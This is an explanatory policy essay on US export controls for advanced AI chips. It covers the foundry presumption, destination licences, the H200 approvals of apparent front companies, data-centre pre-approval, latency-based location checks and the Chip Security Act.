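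In January 2025 BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules". A foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip, broadly one made with a 16-nanometre process or better, must now presume that the chip falls under entry 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It doesn't need to have noticed anything odd. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

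1. The chip's designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or counts as an authorised one.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests to limits on what the chip can do.
3. A packaging company on another BIS list packages the chip.

All three routes also involve attestations and reports to BIS. The basic limit for the packaging routes is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. BIS counts the transistors in the whole package because a customer could otherwise order several small chips and have someone join them later.

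A large AI chip of 600 square millimetres, at 90 million transistors per square millimetre, has 54 billion transistors, which exceeds the limit whatever the customer says about the chip. Under the red flag BIS published for foundries in October 2023, a foundry only had to make enquiries about a similar chip with high-bandwidth memory, and a plausible customer might have satisfied it. The presumption would therefore probably have stopped an order like the one behind the Huawei chips, unless BIS had already accepted the designer as trustworthy.

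The presumption only settles how to classify the chip. Whether the chip needs a licence then depends on where it is going and where the customer has its headquarters. ArentFox Schiff points out that the presumption also doesn't apply to finished computers under entry 4A090, so it would not have covered the servers in the American smuggling cases.

Small designers have the most reason to object. A start-up with a 40-billion-transistor chip for network equipment does not qualify under the basic packaging limit, even though its chip has nothing to do with AI. It has to get BIS's approval or apply for a licence, while an established competitor on the approved list can have its chips made straight away.

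The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects designers without approved or authorised status, and that it depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. But the test now relies less on physical facts about the chip, such as its transistor count, and more on corporate facts about the designer, such as who owns it. These corporate facts are harder for a foundry to verify, and a front company can arrange them.

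### Licences by destination

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS already required one for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but these five countries are large markets with mostly ordinary buyers. BIS chose them for their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A seller who ships to Malaysia without a licence breaks the rule even if nothing about the buyer looks suspicious.

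The choice of Southeast Asia fits the evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the C4ADS study of smuggling routes, identifies transshipment through the region as one likely way for restricted Nvidia chips to reach China. Alleged smugglers used freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia and buyers in Thailand, and Chinese customs recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded shipping to China. There is less public evidence for including Brazil.

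The obvious way around the rule is to place the order from a country outside the five it lists. A list of destinations has much the same weakness as a list of goods, because buyers can see what it leaves out. The Philippine company that ordered 2,000 chips would not need a licence on the basis of destination, but an otherwise identical Malaysian company would. BIS can add the Philippines to the list, but buyers can register a company in another unlisted country faster than BIS can amend the rule.

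Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption spares American cloud companies, which run many of the region's largest data centres and have a lot to lose from a violation. But ALX Solutions, Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American too. A shell company in California could claim the exemption for a warehouse in Johor, and the seller would have to notice that it was a shell. The reports at least give BIS a record of where the chips were supposed to be.

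Local buyers can fairly complain that the rule steers Malaysian customers towards American providers, whether or not BIS intended that. A Malaysian bank must wait for a licence to buy servers for its own data centre, but it can rent the same chips from a nearby American company that didn't have to wait.

The Malaysian government can also point out that in July 2025 it had already used the catch-all clause in its own strategic trade law to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. America's partners had earlier protested against the worldwide licensing in the AI Diffusion Rule. A rule covering five countries would intrude much less, and BIS can reply that Malaysia's permit requirement achieves little if servers keep leaving without permits. But American officials need these governments' consent for inspections, so a rule that offends them could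 make diversion harder to investigate.

### Do officials judge better than sellers?

Moving a decision from a seller to BIS makes sense only if BIS decides better. Officials can read intelligence reports, compare applications from competing sellers and ask other departments for their views, and they don't earn money from the sale. But BIS approved many of the sensitive exports to Iraq in the 1980s, and its recent decisions on the H200 also raise doubts about its judgement.

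President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, subject to BIS's review of the companies involved. New Matrix, one of the companies that passed, received permission to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times report, describes the company's registered address in a Beijing industrial park as an empty grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company. The park's management had no record of it either, according to Times of AI's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026).

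New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026, so it had probably existed for less than a year when BIS reviewed it. There was little information about it online. Times of AI reported that Chinese corporate filings link two of its main owners to Wise Road, an investment firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for businesses in Wise Road's network.

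BIS tells sellers of advanced chips to look for most of these signs: no purchases before October 2022, little online presence, no real business at the address, and links to a listed company. A seller who found all of them would have had to resolve them before shipping. The signs do not prove that New Matrix is a front, because the reporters visited after the approval, the company may operate elsewhere, and its owners' other investments may be unrelated. New Matrix did not answer the newspaper's questions.

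It was also the second such case. In September The New York Times had reported that Maginfra, another approved company, had an office that appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to the listed server maker Inspur. About two dozen Chinese firms have received approval to buy or handle H200s, and many of them, including Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, are easy to identify. Two doubtful firms among them would be a poor result for a process meant to exclude such firms.

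A BIS spokesman replied that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026. Penalties and officers help to catch violations, but they don't explain why BIS approved New Matrix. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, argued that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, by Tom's Hardware, quotes Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, who was concerned that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms.

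Pressure from senior officials may be part of the explanation. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, by The Information, cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them say he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). If so, the review by several departments worked as it should by producing objections, but a senior official overruled them. There is no public evidence that this happened with New Matrix.

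Officials face financial pressure too. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25 per cent of its H200 sales to China. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the US government's share would be $3.75 billion, more than ten times the penalties BIS imposed in 2025.

Those chips also show how much can depend on a licensing decision. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so 600,000 of them come close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing's policy of favouring domestic chips has since kept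 most of them out of Chinese data centres. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed chips of this family to China.

The H200 approvals followed a political decision to permit sales, so they are not a fair sample of BIS's work. Officials told to refuse doubtful buyers might screen them well. But a licence requirement works only as well as the policy behind it, and BIS could also miss a front company if, like the seller, it has not visited the company's office.

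### Approving data centres in advance

Reviewing every order is slow, and officials may see the same honest buyer many times. Under a validated end-user programme, they review the buyer once. BIS opened a version for data centres with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An operator could apply to BIS and accept security measures, reporting and reviews if it was in a country where advanced chips need a licence, but outside Group D:5. Exporters could then send it chips and most other listed equipment for its data centre without a licence for each order.

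The approval covered one operator at specific sites. The operator could move equipment within the country only to its other approved sites, and needed separate authorisation to reexport it to anyone else. A seller would have much less to investigate, because it could look up the buyer and the site on a published list.

BIS had run a similar programme for ordinary dual-use goods in China since 2007, and its record is mixed. The Wisconsin Project reported in 2008 that two of the first five approved companies had close ties to China's military industry. A single thorough review can therefore still admit the wrong buyer, who then receives many shipments without further review. Honest buyers can also lose their approval. In 2025 BIS gave the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix 120 days' notice that it was ending the approvals for their Chinese factories.

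There seem to be no public figures on how many data centres applied to the 2024 programme, how many BIS approved or how long approval took. The timing gave operators little reason to prepare a long application for a status that might soon disappear. Three months after the programme opened, the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two new kinds of approval, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

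Pre-approval was also of little use to operators in Malaysia or Singapore while nobody needed a licence to supply them. The five-country requirement changes that, because approval could save a Malaysian data centre's suppliers from applying separately for every order. Large operators would benefit most, since they can afford the compliance staff. But approval would not determine who rents the chips. If an approved operator takes on a big Chinese customer, its business has changed since officials reviewed it, and the operator would still be subject to section 744.24.

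### Checking where a chip is

Licences and approvals depend on what the buyer says before the sale. Location verification would check afterwards whether the chip is where the buyer said it would be. The leading proposal is to time how long the chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip replies with a code that proves its identity. Since nothing travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, by AI Frontiers, explains that satellite receivers are unsuitable because their signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

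Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres away. That rules out China, because its nearest part, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be in southern China or the network could be slow. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless another device can answer with the chip's secret code.

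The Semiconductor Industry Association, which says its members account for more than 99 per cent of US chip industry revenue (SIA, 2025), called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster says its staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), by Newsroom America, adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. The delay method has also been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports chip tracking.

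Nvidia has also begun to use its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that by 30 November Nvidia was requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use the system to prove where their chips were. Earlier that month, Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, cited Bloomberg as reporting that enrolling did not automatically mean sharing location data with Nvidia or the US authorities. A location record that only the customer can see would be little better than the customer's word.

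Cost is a weaker objection than industry suggests, although estimates have risen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, an AI policy research institute, estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". CSET prefers a central system of pings, run by an independent organisation to avoid conflicts of interest, with inspectors who follow up when a chip isn't where it should be.

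The Super Micro case suggests that such a system could detect diversion sooner. The servers had allegedly been gone for about three months before the company's team counted the replicas. Weekly pings would have shown within days that the working chips had moved or stopped responding, and the replicas could not have responded in their place.

A chip that fails to respond to a location check has not necessarily been stolen, though. Suppose 5 million chips abroad have to respond every week, and 1 per cent fail to because they are broken, switched off or still in boxes. Inspectors would have 50,000 harmless failures to explain. They would do better to look for groups, since 16,000 chips that stop responding together at one customer are hard to overlook. CSET therefore expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too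 little attention.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, negotiators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions of the defence bill that existed by October, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee. Negotiators were due to release a final text in December, and the Act does not seem to have become law by 5 December.

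The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips going abroad. Pings would qualify, but so would on-site audits or attestations by companies. An attestation is much like the signed certificates that GAO's investigators and the Georgia defendants supplied easily. Audits could be better, but the bill calls for "periodic" ones. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, so that a company cannot move the evidence first. The replicas in the Super Micro case support that objection.

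Foreign buyers may worry about what else the mechanism could do. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A Brazilian bank might have the same fear without any political motive. Supporters reply that the bill would not require such features, and *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read to require a kill switch or a mechanism to disable chips outside a permitted area. Delay checks also reveal only a rough distance and none of the customer's data. The clause is a good legal answer, but a US statute may not reassure buyers who distrust American technology.

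Even a correct ping shows only roughly where a chip is, not who has logged in, which company is paying or whether the program is a shopping model or a weapons model. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, by Tech Policy Press, argues that a chip's location means something only in context. Megaspeed's chips in Johor could have answered every ping correctly while Alibaba used them from China. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad in August 2026.

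### What would still depend on red flags

Each alternative replaces some of the seller's judgement, at a different cost and with a different way round it.

| Rule | Cost and speed | Likely evasion | Lawful buyers most affected | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry presumption | Quick for approved designers, slow for others | A trusted-looking designer that passes chips on | Small chip designers | Whether the designer is acting for someone else |
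| Licence by destination | An application and a wait | An unlisted country, or an American shell company | Local companies in the five countries | The true destination and user |
| Pre-approved data centre | One long review, then quick deliveries | New owners or customers after approval | Small operators | Whether the operator has changed |
| Location check | Equipment and inspectors, but little delay to sales | Keeping chips offline, or renting them remotely | Buyers who distrust tracking | Why a chip is silent, and who is using it |

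Fixed rules make the knowledge standard less important in some cases. BIS doesn't have to prove what a seller knew if chips went to Malaysia without a licence, or if a foundry ignored the presumption. This makes it easier to punish careless sellers, and sellers no longer gain an advantage by not asking questions. Careful sellers also get a clearer answer about what is allowed.

But a buyer who would be refused a licence has more reason to lie about where the chips are going. If a Malaysian company's owners order through a second company in Manila instead, the server maker can detect this only from the usual red flags, which it still has to interpret.
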